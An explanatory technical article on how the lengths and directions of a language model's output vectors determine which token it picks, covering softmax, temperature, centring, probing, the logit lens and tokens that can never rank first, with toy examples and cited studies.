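# How the length and direction of output vectors affect which token a language model picks

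## How a language model turns a hidden state into a token

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a digit, and the model's vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands long. Nearly all of the computation goes into producing one vector, the hidden state. The last step scores each token by taking the dot product of the hidden state and a stored vector for that token, called its output vector. The score depends on the angle between the two vectors and on their lengths. A token can score lower than another because its output vector points away from the hidden state, or because the other token's output vector is longer, even if its own is almost perfectly aligned with the hidden state.

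### From the last layer to a probability

Most current language models are transformers, which keep one vector for each position in the text and add an update to it at every layer. The model predicts the next token from only the vector at the last position. That vector also contains information from earlier positions, which the attention steps inside the layers have mixed in.

After the last layer comes a final normalization, which strips this raw vector, $r$, of its own length. GPT-2 and other older models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. The Llama and Qwen families use a simpler version, RMSNorm:

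$$h = \gamma \odot \frac{r}{\sqrt{\|r\|^2/d + \epsilon}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $d$ is the number of coordinates, $\gamma$ holds the learned weights, $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling every coordinate of $r$ leaves $h$ practically unchanged.

The output vectors are the rows of the unembedding matrix, one per token. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters, the matrix has 151,936 rows of 4,096 numbers, according to Xu (2026) in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, so the other 267 rows are reserved or padding. Some models use the same matrix for input and output, so a token's output vector is also its input vector, and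 editing one changes the other. In the *Ministral 3* (2026) family, the 3-billion-parameter model shares the matrix to save parameters, while the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models do not.

A token's score, its logit, is the dot product of its output vector $w_i$ with the hidden state, plus a bias $b_i$ if the model has one:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i = \|h\|\,\|w_i\|\cos\theta_i + b_i$$

The second form splits the score into the norm (Euclidean length) of the hidden state, the norm of the output vector, and the cosine of the angle $\theta_i$ between them. The output vectors stay fixed once training ends, but the hidden state changes with the text, so the same token can score high in one context and low in another.

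Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only differences between logits affect the token probabilities. In Xu's example, a model may assign high probability to both "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the". Raising both logits equally does not affect the choice between them, but a much smaller change in their difference can reverse it. Subtracting the average output vector from every row, called centring, therefore changes the norms without changing any probability.

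### Three tokens in two dimensions

Suppose a text contains a list of seven cats, followed by the question "How many cats are there?" The model has no biases, its vocabulary has three tokens, "7", "8" and "The", and its vectors have two coordinates. The last layer produces $r = (7, 1)$. Its root mean square is $\sqrt{(49+1)/2} = 5$, so RMSNorm with all learned weights at 1 gives $h = (1.4, 0.2)$, with norm 1.41.

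| Token | Output vector | Norm | Cosine with $h$ | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "7" | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 0.80 | 3.20 | 0.38 |
| "8" | (0.4, 2.8) | 2.83 | 0.28 | 1.12 | 0.05 |
| "The" | (3, −3) | 4.24 | 0.60 | 3.60 | 0.57 |

The output vector for "7" lies closest in direction to the hidden state. "The" wins anyway, because its vector is half as long again.

### Why the hidden state's length acts like a temperature

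The norm of $h$ is a factor in every token's logit, so doubling it doubles all three logits and changes the probabilities to 0.31, 0.005 and 0.69. Halving the norm gives probabilities of 0.39, 0.14 and 0.47. "The" remains the most likely token in both cases.

Temperature, which users adjust to make a model's text more or less random, works the same way. It divides every logit by the same positive number, which never changes their order. In a four-token example from Hydari and Iqbal's *The Token Not Taken* (2026), raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 to 2 lowers the leading token's probability from 0.87 to 0.64 to 0.45, but that token stays in the lead. Mattei and Loureiro proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) that the only linear changes to the logits that always preserve the winner are multiplying them all by one positive number and adding a shared amount to them all. Lengthening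 only one token's output vector does neither, so it can change which token wins. Without biases, changing the hidden state's length only multiplies all the logits by one positive number, so it cannot change the winner.

When tokens have biases, scaling the hidden state can change which token wins, because the biases do not scale with it. For example, with a bias of 0.5, "7" has a logit of 3.7 and beats the other token, which has 3.6. Doubling the hidden state raises these logits to 6.9 and 7.2, so the other token wins.

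A model can have such biases even if its output layer has no bias terms. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) points out that GPT-2's output layer has none, but its final LayerNorm adds the same learned vector to every hidden state (RMSNorm does not). The dot product of that vector with a token's output vector is the same in every context, so it acts as a bias for the token. When Kobayashi and colleagues removed the vector from GPT-2 small, common words became less likely and rare words more likely. The KL divergence between the model's average prediction and the word frequencies of its training text, which is zero when the two match, rose from 0.14 to 0.83. In the two largest GPT-2 models, it rose only to 0.17.

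Before the learned weights, RMSNorm gives every vector a norm of about $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 for a model with 4,096 coordinates. A model can still control its confidence by changing the vector's length before normalization. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that some neurons in the last layer add a great deal of length in directions that the unembedding matrix almost ignores, roughly a dozen of the 768 directions in GPT-2 small. The normalization then shrinks the whole vector, including the part that affects the logits, so the logits move closer together. To test this, they set each neuron to its average value twice, once letting the normalization's divisor change and once holding it fixed. Fixing the divisor removed much of the effect on the model's loss for the six neurons they had singled out, but made no significant difference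 for 100 random neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) had already reported that increasing the activation of one such neuron makes the prediction more uncertain and largely keeps the order of the tokens.

The directions that the unembedding matrix almost ignores have little effect on scores across the whole vocabulary, but they can affect which token ranks first, since that choice is usually between a few candidates. In ten open models, Xu changed hidden states along the 5 percent of directions that the matrix amplifies least. On average, the predictions moved several times as much as under random changes of the same length, because the leading candidates tend to differ along those directions. The temperature rule is exact when a hidden state changes length but keeps its direction, and approximate when a neuron adds length in a new direction.

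### Three ways to score an answer

The argmax is the item with the highest value. The full-vocabulary argmax is the token with the highest logit among all tokens. The restricted argmax is the token with the highest logit within a set the experimenter chose, such as the digits 1 to 9.

Over the full vocabulary, the toy model above picks "The", which is wrong. When the experimenter restricts the choice to "7" and "8", the same model picks "7", the correct count, because "The" is no longer an option. A restricted score measures whether the model ranks the right digit above the other digits, not whether it would output a digit at all.

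In greedy generation, the third measure, the model outputs the full-vocabulary argmax, appends it to the text, computes a new hidden state and repeats. (Chat use often samples each token at random according to its probability instead.) An experimenter then extracts the answer from the output, for instance by taking the first whole number. This can recover a correct answer that the full-vocabulary argmax alone misses, since a model that opens with "The" may go on to write "The answer is 7". It can also turn a correct first token into a wrong answer, as when the model follows a correct "7" with a "2" and the extracted number is 72.

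These measures can give very different accuracies on the same task, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, tested Qwen3-8B on counting questions. The model scored 13.7 percent when the argmax was restricted to nine digits, 0.0 percent when it was taken over the full vocabulary, and 7.2 percent in greedy generation. Guessing among nine digits would give about 11 percent.

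### Reading the layers before the output

Two tools help to find out what a model has computed before the unembedding matrix comes into play.

A linear probe is a small linear model that a researcher trains to predict some quantity, such as a count, from the internal vectors of a language model whose own weights stay fixed. If the probe does well on new texts, the vectors contain the quantity in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Probes often work better on an earlier layer than on the last one. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, ran more than 144,000 probing evaluations on vision and language models. For the language models, probing at a fixed point about 60 percent of the way through the network achieved, on average, 86 percent of the improvement over the last layer that the best location gave. They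 averaged the vectors over all tokens of a text, which suits text classification, a quite different task from predicting the next token. A probe also learns its own direction for the quantity, which may be entirely different from the directions of the digits' output vectors, so a successful probe is evidence that the model contains the information but only weak evidence that the model uses it.

The logit lens, which needs no training, takes the vector from an earlier layer, applies the final normalization and the unembedding matrix as though that layer were the last, and lists the tokens that would score highest. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. In GPT-2, the lists often started as nonsense or shallow guesses and converged on the final prediction well before the last layer, though a rare word that the model had to copy from earlier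 in the text appeared only at the very end. The method assumes that early layers represent the same things with the same directions as the last layer. That assumption can fail. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens gave no plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT Neo.

Probes and the logit lens can together show that a model encodes the correct answer but later favors a wrong one. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), probes could read the correct count from the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B onward. Under the logit lens, a wrong answer took a permanent lead in each of the three models that failed, between 85 and 93 percent of the way through the model and before the output layer.

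A model can fail to output a token because the token's output vector is too short, because it points the wrong way, or because of a problem before the output layer. In the toy model, lengthening the vector for "7" by a little more than an eighth makes "7" win. Turning the vector to point along the hidden state, without changing its length, also makes "7" win by raising its logit to 4.0. "7" wins again if the output vectors stay the same but the earlier layers produce the hidden state (1, 1), which gives logits of 4.0 for "7", 3.2 for "8" and 0 for "The". Since all three changes work, the success of any one of them does not establish what was wrong.

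## What the algebra says about length and angle

The three-token model picks the token with the longer output vector over the token with the better-aligned one. This does not always happen, and a little algebra shows when it does. The algebra also shows that the split between length and angle is less well defined than it looks, because output vectors with quite different norms can give the same predictions.

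### When one token beats another

Let $a$ and $b$ be the output vectors of tokens A and B, at angles $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ to the hidden state $h$. Without biases, A has the higher logit when

$$\|a\|\cos\theta_A > \|b\|\cos\theta_B$$

The norm of $h$ multiplies both sides and drops out. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, write the condition as a ratio of norms against a ratio of cosines:

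$$\frac{\|a\|}{\|b\|} > \frac{\cos\theta_B}{\cos\theta_A}$$

A vector half as long as another therefore needs more than twice the cosine to produce a higher logit. This form assumes that $\cos\theta_A$ is positive, since dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality.

Demeter and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that norms varied widely between words while angles fell into a narrow range. They suggest that norms therefore dominate the logits. A narrow range of angles is weak evidence for that. Angles of 88.3 and 89.4 degrees are close together, but their cosines are about 0.03 and 0.01, so the vector at 89.4 degrees would need to be nearly three times as long to produce the same logit.

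Subtracting one logit from the other gives a condition that works for every sign:

$$z_A - z_B = h \cdot (a - b)$$

A beats B when the difference between their logits is positive. This difference is also the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. The hidden states that produce a tie form a flat boundary through the origin, at right angles to $a - b$, and A wins on one side of it. Each token gets exactly half of all directions, whatever the two norms are. A long vector therefore has no overall advantage between only two tokens, because it gains in the directions it points toward and loses in the opposite ones.

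In the toy model, the output vector for "The" has a cosine of 0.60 with the hidden state (1.4, 0.2), and the token's logit is 3.6. With the hidden state (0.2, 1.4), which has the same norm, the cosine is −0.60 and the logit is −3.6. Doubling the length of the output vector would double these logits to 7.2 and −7.2. Lengthening an output vector raises its token's logit when the vector's cosine with the hidden state is positive, lowers it when the cosine is negative, and leaves it at zero when the two are at a right angle. If two output vectors make the same obtuse angle with the hidden state, the shorter one gives the higher logit.

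### A hidden state that points straight at a token

Suppose the earlier layers produce a hidden state pointing exactly along $a$. Its cosine with $a$ is 1, and its cosine with $b$ is the cosine of the angle $\varphi$ between the two output vectors. A then beats B only if

$$\|a\| > \|b\|\cos\varphi$$

This is the own-direction rule. The right-hand side is the length of the projection of $b$ onto the line through $a$, and $a$ must be longer than that projection.

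Suppose tokens A and B have output vectors $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (1, \sqrt{3})$, which have lengths 1 and 2 and lie 60 degrees apart. If the hidden state points along $a$, the tokens tie, because the projection of $b$ onto $a$ has length $2\cos 60^\circ = 1$, the same as the length of $a$. If the angle shrinks to 45 degrees and the lengths stay the same, the projection grows to 1.41 and B wins. At 90 degrees or more, B cannot win for this hidden state, however long its vector is.

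A token that loses when the hidden state points along its own vector may still win when the hidden state points in another direction. In the 45-degree case, $b$ is (1.41, 1.41), and the hidden state (0, −1) gives A a logit of 0 and B a logit of −1.41, so A wins. For a hidden state of fixed length, A's lead over B is largest in the direction of $a - b$, which combines A's vector with the reverse of B's.

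With a full vocabulary, a token ranks first only if the hidden state gives it a higher logit than every other token, and a direction that puts it ahead of one token may put it behind another. Demeter and colleagues proved that no direction works for a token whose vector lies inside the convex hull of the others. This cannot happen in a model without biases if all the vectors have the same length and no two coincide. The cosine between any two of them is then below 1, so each token ranks first when the hidden state points in the direction of its vector.

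### Vectors that lie close together

The output vectors of related tokens often point in similar directions. Write two of them as a shared part plus a remainder, $a = s + a'$ and $b = s + b'$. Then

$$h \cdot (a - b) = h \cdot (a' - b')$$

The shared part $s$ cancels when one token's logit is subtracted from the other's. A hidden state with a large component along $s$ raises both tokens against the rest of the vocabulary, but which of the two ranks higher depends only on the remainders.

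If two output vectors have norm $L$ and the cosine between them is $c$, their difference has length $L\sqrt{2(1-c)}$. This length is half of what it would be at right angles when the cosine is 0.75, and a tenth when it is 0.99. The largest lead that a hidden state of a given length can give one token over the other shrinks in the same proportion. Smaller disturbances can then change which token wins, but a hidden state can still favor one over the other as long as the vectors differ.

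Garcia goes further, arguing from a mean cosine of 0.735 among the digit vectors that a single count direction cannot select one digit while suppressing the other eight. A constructed example shows that closeness alone does not prevent this. Give digit $k$ the output vector $(100, k, -k^2/2)$, and let a count of $n$ produce the hidden state $(1, n, 1)$. The logit of digit $k$ is

$$100 + nk - \frac{k^2}{2} = 100 + \frac{n^2}{2} - \frac{(n-k)^2}{2}$$

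which is highest when $k = n$. The cosines among the nine vectors are all above 0.92, and only one coordinate of the hidden state varies with the count, yet the right digit always wins, by 0.5 over its neighbors. Replacing 100 with a million pushes the cosines almost to 1 and leaves that lead at 0.5. Normalizing the hidden state would not change the winner. The example establishes only that such an arrangement can exist. Whether training finds one is an empirical matter.

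In real models, the choice of token depends in large part on the small differences. Xu took the output vectors of the two most probable tokens in each text and measured what share of the squared length of their difference lay in the 5 percent of directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least. The share was several times 5 percent, compared with less than 5 percent for two tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. Xu also replaced the part of a text's hidden state in those directions with the corresponding part from another text, whose most probable token was the first text's second most probable. In almost every model, this shifted the odds between the first text's top two tokens toward the other text's top token more than random replacements of the same length did.

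### If hidden states pointed in random directions

A longer output vector can greatly help a token compete against thousands of others, even though it gives no overall advantage against a single rival. The simplest way to estimate this effect is to assume that hidden states point in every direction equally often.

If each coordinate of $h$ is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, which favors no direction, then the dot product of $h$ with a fixed vector $w$ is also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\|w\|$. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) builds a search method on this textbook fact. It also means that a longer vector produces more extreme logits, both high and low. Only a high logit can get a token picked, and in a large vocabulary it has to be extremely high.

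Now take 152,000 tokens, about the size of Qwen3-8B's vocabulary. Give all of them norm 1 except for one with norm 0.89, since Garcia found the digit vectors in that model to be 11 percent shorter than average. Let $Q(x)$ be the probability that a standard normal draw exceeds $x$. The estimate takes three steps:

1. The highest of 152,000 draws typically lies near the value $m$ at which $Q(m) = 1/152{,}000$, which is 4.36.
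2. The short vector has a standard deviation of only 0.89, so to reach 4.36 it needs a draw of $4.36/0.89 = 4.90$ standard deviations.
3. $Q(4.36)$ is about $6.6 \times 10^{-6}$ and $Q(4.90)$ is about $4.9 \times 10^{-7}$, so the short vector gets there about 13 times less often.

The winning score varies from one hidden state to the next, and an exact calculation averages over it. With $\phi$ for the normal density, $\Phi = 1 - Q$ and $N$ tokens in all, the short vector wins with probability

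$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \phi(x)\,\Phi(0.89x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

For $N = 152{,}000$ this is about $5.5 \times 10^{-7}$, or one win in 1.8 million hidden states. A token of full length wins once in 152,000. The 11 percent gap thus cuts the win rate by a factor of 12, and nearly all of that comes from the number of competitors:

| Tokens in the vocabulary | Win rate at full length | Win rate when 11% shorter | Reduction |
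|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | none |
| 10 | 10% | 8.1% | 1.2-fold |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.029% | 3.4-fold |
| 152,000 | 0.00066% | 0.000055% | 12-fold |

The same effect appears in search systems that look for the stored item whose dot product with a query is largest. In *Understanding and Improving Proximity Graph based Maximum Inner Product Search*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 queries on each of four datasets. The longest 5 percent of items made up between 87.5 and 100 percent of the top-ten results. In one dataset of music ratings, an item at the 95th percentile of length was only 1.16 times as long as the median item. Liu and colleagues calculated that, when both dot products are positive, such an item has the larger dot product only 56 percent of the time (their formula gives 55). They attributed the rest of the bias to the number of items. When they randomly removed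 items from an image dataset, which keeps the distribution of lengths the same, the longest items made up a smaller share of the results.

Their explanation exaggerates the compounding because it multiplies the chances of winning each pairwise contest. With equal norms, this would give an item with 10 rivals about a one in a thousand chance of winning, but the true chance is one in 11. The contests are not independent, because an item that has beaten nine rivals probably has a high score and will probably beat the tenth.

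The 12-fold figure assumes that the model has no biases, that all the competitors have the same norm, that the logits are independent of each other, and that hidden states point in random directions. The last assumption is the least realistic. If the competitors' norms varied around the same average, the longest vectors would raise the score to beat, and the short vector would do worse. Independence strictly requires output vectors at right angles to each other. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 such vectors, although random vectors there come close, with typical cosines of about 0.016.

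In a simulation, Garcia drew 10,000 random hidden states and found that digits won 0.0 percent of the time. By the estimate above, nine tokens of full length would win an average of 0.6 times in that many draws, and more often than not they would win none. The result is therefore almost no evidence about the digits' length.

### Why real hidden states are not random

If hidden states were random, a model would output a comma about as often as any obscure token with an output vector of the same length. Training prevents this by adjusting the layers that produce the hidden state until it points in a direction that gives the correct next token a high score.

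*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) identifies one way that models favor frequent tokens. In many models, a few coordinates of the last layer take extreme values on most inputs, which raises the logits of frequent tokens through the unembedding matrix. The other coordinates can together outweigh them when the context favors a different token. Vectors in search systems also depart from randomness. *Local Orthogonal Decomposition for Maximum Inner Product Search* (2019) reports that real queries lie much closer to the centers of clusters of stored items than its theorem for random directions predicts.

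GPT-2 small is the clearest counterexample to the random-direction estimate. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, found that many of its longest output vectors belong to very rare tokens, including "glitch tokens" such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", which the model hardly saw in training. If hidden states pointed in random directions, these tokens would be among the most frequent outputs. But the final LayerNorm adds a constant vector to every hidden state, and longer token vectors tend to have a more negative dot product with it, which lowers those tokens' scores. The random-direction estimate measures what length would do by itself, but it does not predict how often a trained model will output a token.

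### Adding one vector to every row

A more basic problem with using norms to explain token choice is that they can change without changing any probability. Adding any vector $v$ to every output vector changes every logit by the same amount, $v \cdot h$, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. Centring is one such shift. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) states this result as a proposition for centring a matrix without biases, in exact arithmetic.

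In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) use centring to keep logits small during training, because computers round large numbers more coarsely. If one token has a logit of 128.5 and ten others have logits of 128, the first token's probability is 0.142. Rounding its logit to 128 lowers that probability to 0.091.

The norms and cosines do change, sometimes greatly. Here is the toy model again, with the hidden state (1.4, 0.2), in its original form and after subtracting either the average row, (1.8, 0.6), or an arbitrary vector, (2, −2), from every row.

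| Token | Original norm and cosine | After subtracting the average | After subtracting (2, −2) | Probability in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "7" | 2.83, 0.80 | 1.41, 0.28 | 4.00, 0.14 | 0.38 |
| "8" | 2.83, 0.28 | 2.61, −0.41 | 5.06, −0.18 | 0.05 |
| "The" | 4.24, 0.60 | 3.79, 0.18 | 1.41, 0.60 | 0.57 |

In the original form, "The" wins because of its vector's length. After we subtract (2, −2) from all three vectors, its vector is the shortest, and it wins because it has the best angle. The subtraction doesn't change the model's probabilities in any context, so both explanations fit the same model. A ranking of tokens by raw norm therefore depends on a choice of origin that the model's predictions don't determine.

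With only two tokens, centring turns the output vectors into $(a-b)/2$ and $(b-a)/2$, which have equal length and point in opposite directions. The vectors of norms 1 and 2 at 60 degrees both end up with norm 0.87. The differences between output vectors are the same for any choice of $v$, so $h \cdot (a - b)$ is a safer starting point than the ratio of norms.

Centring the output vectors doesn't change the model's predictions, but it does change the effect of rescaling one of them. For "7" to beat "The", its original vector has to grow by a little more than an eighth, while its centred vector has to grow by more than 71 percent. For "8", lengthening the original vector raises the logit, but lengthening the centred one lowers it, because centring made its cosine negative.

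A large shared component can also produce the narrow range of angles that Demeter and colleagues observed. If every output vector is the same long vector plus a small individual part, they all make similar angles with any hidden state that has a sizable component along the shared vector. Stollenwerk and colleagues describe this pattern in small models trained at high learning rates, where the logits tend to grow out of control. The hidden state lined up with the average output vector, and centring the output vectors greatly reduced the largest cosine between any of them and the hidden state.

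The random-direction estimate has the same ambiguity. The 12-fold reduction assumed that the vectors share no component. Suppose instead that all of them, including the short one, share a component of length 0.5 and are otherwise at right angles to each other. Subtracting that component leaves the short vector with a norm of 0.74 and the others with 0.87, a gap of 15 percent. The short vector's win rate then falls by a factor of about 37, although the gap before subtraction is still 11 percent.

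### Centring before comparing directions

Subtracting the average row is a sensible convention because it minimizes the sum of the squared norms. But the average counts every row equally, including those for rare tokens and unused padding, and an average weighted by how often each token occurs would give different norms.

Centring can also create patterns by itself. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if $K$ centred vectors have equal norms, the average cosine between different ones is exactly $-1/(K-1)$, however they are arranged. This is because the centred vectors sum to zero, so their squared norms and the dot products between different vectors must add up to zero. For the vectors for nine digits, centred on their own average, the average cosine would be −0.125. Finding that value would show that the norms are roughly equal, but nothing about what the model has learned.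 For this reason, the paper withdraws a claim from an earlier report by the same authors.

Yamagiwa and colleagues recommend centring the output vectors before normalizing them (dividing each by its own length). They wanted to label each attention head, a component that moves information between positions, with the tokens most related to it. They projected every output vector onto the directions that a head reads from or writes to, and ranked the tokens by the length of the projection. With raw vectors, the ranking largely reflected the lengths of the vectors themselves. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the length of a token's vector and the length of its projection averaged 0.73. Centring alone reduced this average to 0.61, and normalizing alone changed it to −0.39. Centring and then normalizing brought it closest to zero, at −0.15.

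The order of centring and normalizing matters because normalizing scales the part that all output vectors share by a different amount for each token. If an output vector is $w = \bar{w} + w'$, where $\bar{w}$ is the average, dividing by the norm of $w$ turns the shared part into $\bar{w}/\|w\|$, which no longer cancels in the difference between two tokens' logits. The shared part is large in GPT-2 small, where the average cosine between an output vector and $\bar{w}$ is 0.518. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared each token's dot product with the final LayerNorm's constant vector before and after normalizing. The two sets of values were almost uncorrelated when they normalized the raw vectors, but strongly correlated when they centred the vectors first.

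Their advice suits their question, which was about direction. But for predicting the winning token, dividing by the norm removes each vector's length, which still affects the logits after centring. In the toy model, the centred vector for "7" has a cosine of 0.28 with the hidden state and the one for "The" has 0.18, so comparing directions alone would predict "7", although the model picks "The".

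## Tokens that no hidden state can select

Suppose the toy model gains a fourth token, "9", whose output vector is (1.8, 0.6), the average of the other three. With the hidden state (1.4, 0.2), its logit is 2.64, the average of the other three logits. Its logit is their average for every hidden state, because the dot product with an average equals the average of the dot products. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so "9" never ranks first. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) call such a token unargmaxable in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*.

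### The convex hull theorem

The convex hull of a set of vectors consists of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and sum to one. For the three original tokens it is the triangle with their vectors at its corners. Suppose the output vector of token $t$ lies in the hull of the others:

$$w_t = \sum_{i \neq t} a_i w_i, \qquad a_i \geq 0, \qquad \sum_{i \neq t} a_i = 1$$

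Without biases, its logit is then the same weighted average of the other logits:

$$h \cdot w_t = \sum_{i \neq t} a_i \,(h \cdot w_i) \leq \max_{i \neq t} \, h \cdot w_i$$

A token whose vector lies on the surface of the hull may tie for the highest logit, but a token $t$ whose vector $w_t$ is strictly inside can't, unless the hidden state $h$ is zero. A point a tiny distance from $w_t$ in the direction of $h$ is still inside the hull, so its dot product with $h$ is no higher than the highest of the other logits. But that dot product is higher than the logit of $t$, so some other token must have a higher logit than $t$.

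Conversely, if $w_t$ lies outside the hull of the other vectors, a flat boundary separates it from all of them. A hidden state perpendicular to that boundary and pointing toward the side of $w_t$ gives token $t$ the highest score.

The theorem also limits probabilities. The exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, so

$$p_t \leq \sum_{i \neq t} a_i \, p_i$$

The probability of "9" is therefore at most the average of the other three tokens' probabilities, so it never exceeds one quarter. Any token inside the hull has a probability below one half. Greedy generation never outputs such a token, but random sampling can.

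### Why the norms must differ

In a model without output biases, if all output vectors have the same norm and no two are identical, the own-direction rule implies that each token has the highest logit when the hidden state points along its vector. A token can therefore be unargmaxable only if the norms differ or two vectors are identical. The token with the longest vector also has the highest logit when the hidden state points along that vector, so it is always selectable unless another token has an identical vector.

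A token can be unselectable only if the output vectors have unequal norms, but unequal norms don't guarantee that one is, and a short vector may well be selectable. In the toy model, the vector for "9" leaves the triangle and becomes selectable if it grows by more than 25 percent or shrinks by more than 20 percent. When it is at 70 percent of its original length, the hidden state (−2.2, −1) gives "9" a logit of −3.19, ahead of −3.60 for "The", −3.68 for "8" and −6.40 for "7". Shrinking the vector can move it out of the triangle because the origin lies outside.

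Shifting every vector by the same amount, as centring does, moves the whole hull and doesn't change which tokens are selectable. The equal-norm result therefore holds whenever all the vectors are equally far from some common point, which need not be the origin. The centred vector for "9" is zero, so no rescaling can move it out of the hull.

### Biases and limits on the hidden state

A bias can make it possible to select a token inside the hull. If "9" has a bias of 0.5 and the others have none, "9" has the highest score when the hidden state is zero, since all the dot products are zero. In general, a token is unargmaxable only if some weighted average of the other tokens' vectors equals its own vector and the average of their biases, using the same weights, is at least its own bias.

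If hidden states can be arbitrarily long, biases can't make a token outside the hull unargmaxable, because the token's lead grows with the length of the hidden state while the biases stay fixed. Real hidden states have limited length. If the best direction gives a token a lead of 0.01 per unit of length, and a rival's bias is higher by 1, the hidden state needs a norm above 100 for the token to win. A model that can't produce a hidden state that long will never output the token under greedy decoding. In a model with RMSNorm and no biases, the limit doesn't matter because only the direction of the hidden state decides the winner.

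### The first evidence, from small models

Demeter and colleagues introduced the problem to language modeling in 2020 under the name "stolen probability". They worried about sequences such as "the United States of America", where the last word is fairly infrequent but almost certain given the words before it. If the vector for "America" were inside the hull, the model could not give it a high probability there.

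The experiments used two kinds of model trained on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text. One was AWD-LSTM, a recurrent network of the kind that transformers later replaced. The other was a mixture of softmaxes, which computes several softmax distributions from different hidden states and averages them. The probability bound above still holds after averaging because it holds in each distribution with the same weights.

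Exact convex hull algorithms were too slow above ten dimensions, so Demeter and colleagues used an approximate detector. For each word, it rules out hidden-state directions close to the difference between another word's vector and the word's own, because those directions give the other word a higher score. If no direction is left, the detector classes the word as interior. In a check against an exact algorithm in ten dimensions, almost every word it classed as interior was interior, but it found only 68 percent of the interior words.

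The table shows each word's highest probability anywhere in the training text, averaged over the top 500 words in each group. The trigram column shows the same average for a simple model that uses only the previous two words, calculated over that model's own top 500 interior words.

| Model | Dimensions | Interior words | Other words | Random words | Interior words, trigram model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
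| AWD-LSTM | 50 | 0.004% | 44.3% | 8.1% | 20.7% |
| AWD-LSTM | 100 | 0.018% | 89.2% | 31.3% | 15.6% |
| AWD-LSTM | 200 | 0.113% | 99.0% | 43.3% | 12.5% |
| Mixture | 50 | 0.4% | 76.5% | 22.9% | 16.8% |
| Mixture | 100 | 8.6% | 92.9% | 50.5% | 22.6% |
| Mixture | 200 | 40.0% | 97.3% | 51.4% | 30.9% |

The trigram model predicted some interior words fairly well, so rarity alone doesn't explain their tiny probabilities under AWD-LSTM. The theorem doesn't fully explain them either, because it only keeps an interior word's probability below one half, and these are hundreds or thousands of times lower. In the largest mixture model the problem largely disappears, and interior words get higher probabilities than under the trigram model.

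In the 100-dimensional mixture model, interior words had norms between 1.4 and 2.6. Their maximum probability averaged 1.4 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for other words with norms in that range. This is decent evidence that a vector's position matters as well as its length, though the comparison doesn't control for word frequency.

The number of interior words is much weaker evidence. It fell from 6,155 to 2,064 in AWD-LSTM and from 4,631 to 2,009 in the mixture model as the number of dimensions increased. But for each model, Demeter and colleagues set the detector's angle to the smallest value that would class at least 1,000 words as interior, which guaranteed a sizable group in every model. The ten-dimensional check also provides little evidence of the detector's accuracy in 200 dimensions.

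They also mixed in the trigram model, with a weight of 20 percent, in contexts where an interior word had occurred in training. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, fell from 645.6 to 306.7 for interior words in the test text. Over the whole test text it fell only from 67.4 to 67.0, so interior words accounted for little of the total error even in this small model.

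### An exact test

Grivas and colleagues replaced the approximate detector with a test that gives a definite answer and includes biases. Token $t$ wins if the hidden state satisfies one inequality for every other token $i$:

$$(w_i - w_t) \cdot h + (b_i - b_t) < 0$$

Each inequality keeps the hidden states on one side of a flat boundary. If some hidden state satisfies all of them, the token is selectable. Otherwise it is unargmaxable. A linear program, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints, can settle this. Theirs looks for the largest ball that fits inside the token's winning region, with center $h$ and radius $r$:

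$$\text{maximize } r \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_i - w_t) \cdot h + r\,\|w_i - w_t\| \leq b_t - b_i \ \text{ for all } i \neq t$$

The search limits every coordinate of $h$ to between −100 and 100, because without biases the region where a token wins extends forever and has no largest ball. A feasible solution gives both a hidden state where the token wins and an indication of how much room surrounds that state.

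Running this program for every token would have taken too long, so they first tried a quick search. It starts with the token's own output vector as the hidden state. If another token scores highest, the search reflects the hidden state across the boundary where the two tie, so the original token now leads the other by as much as it trailed before. It repeats this with whichever token scores highest next, for up to 2,500 steps.

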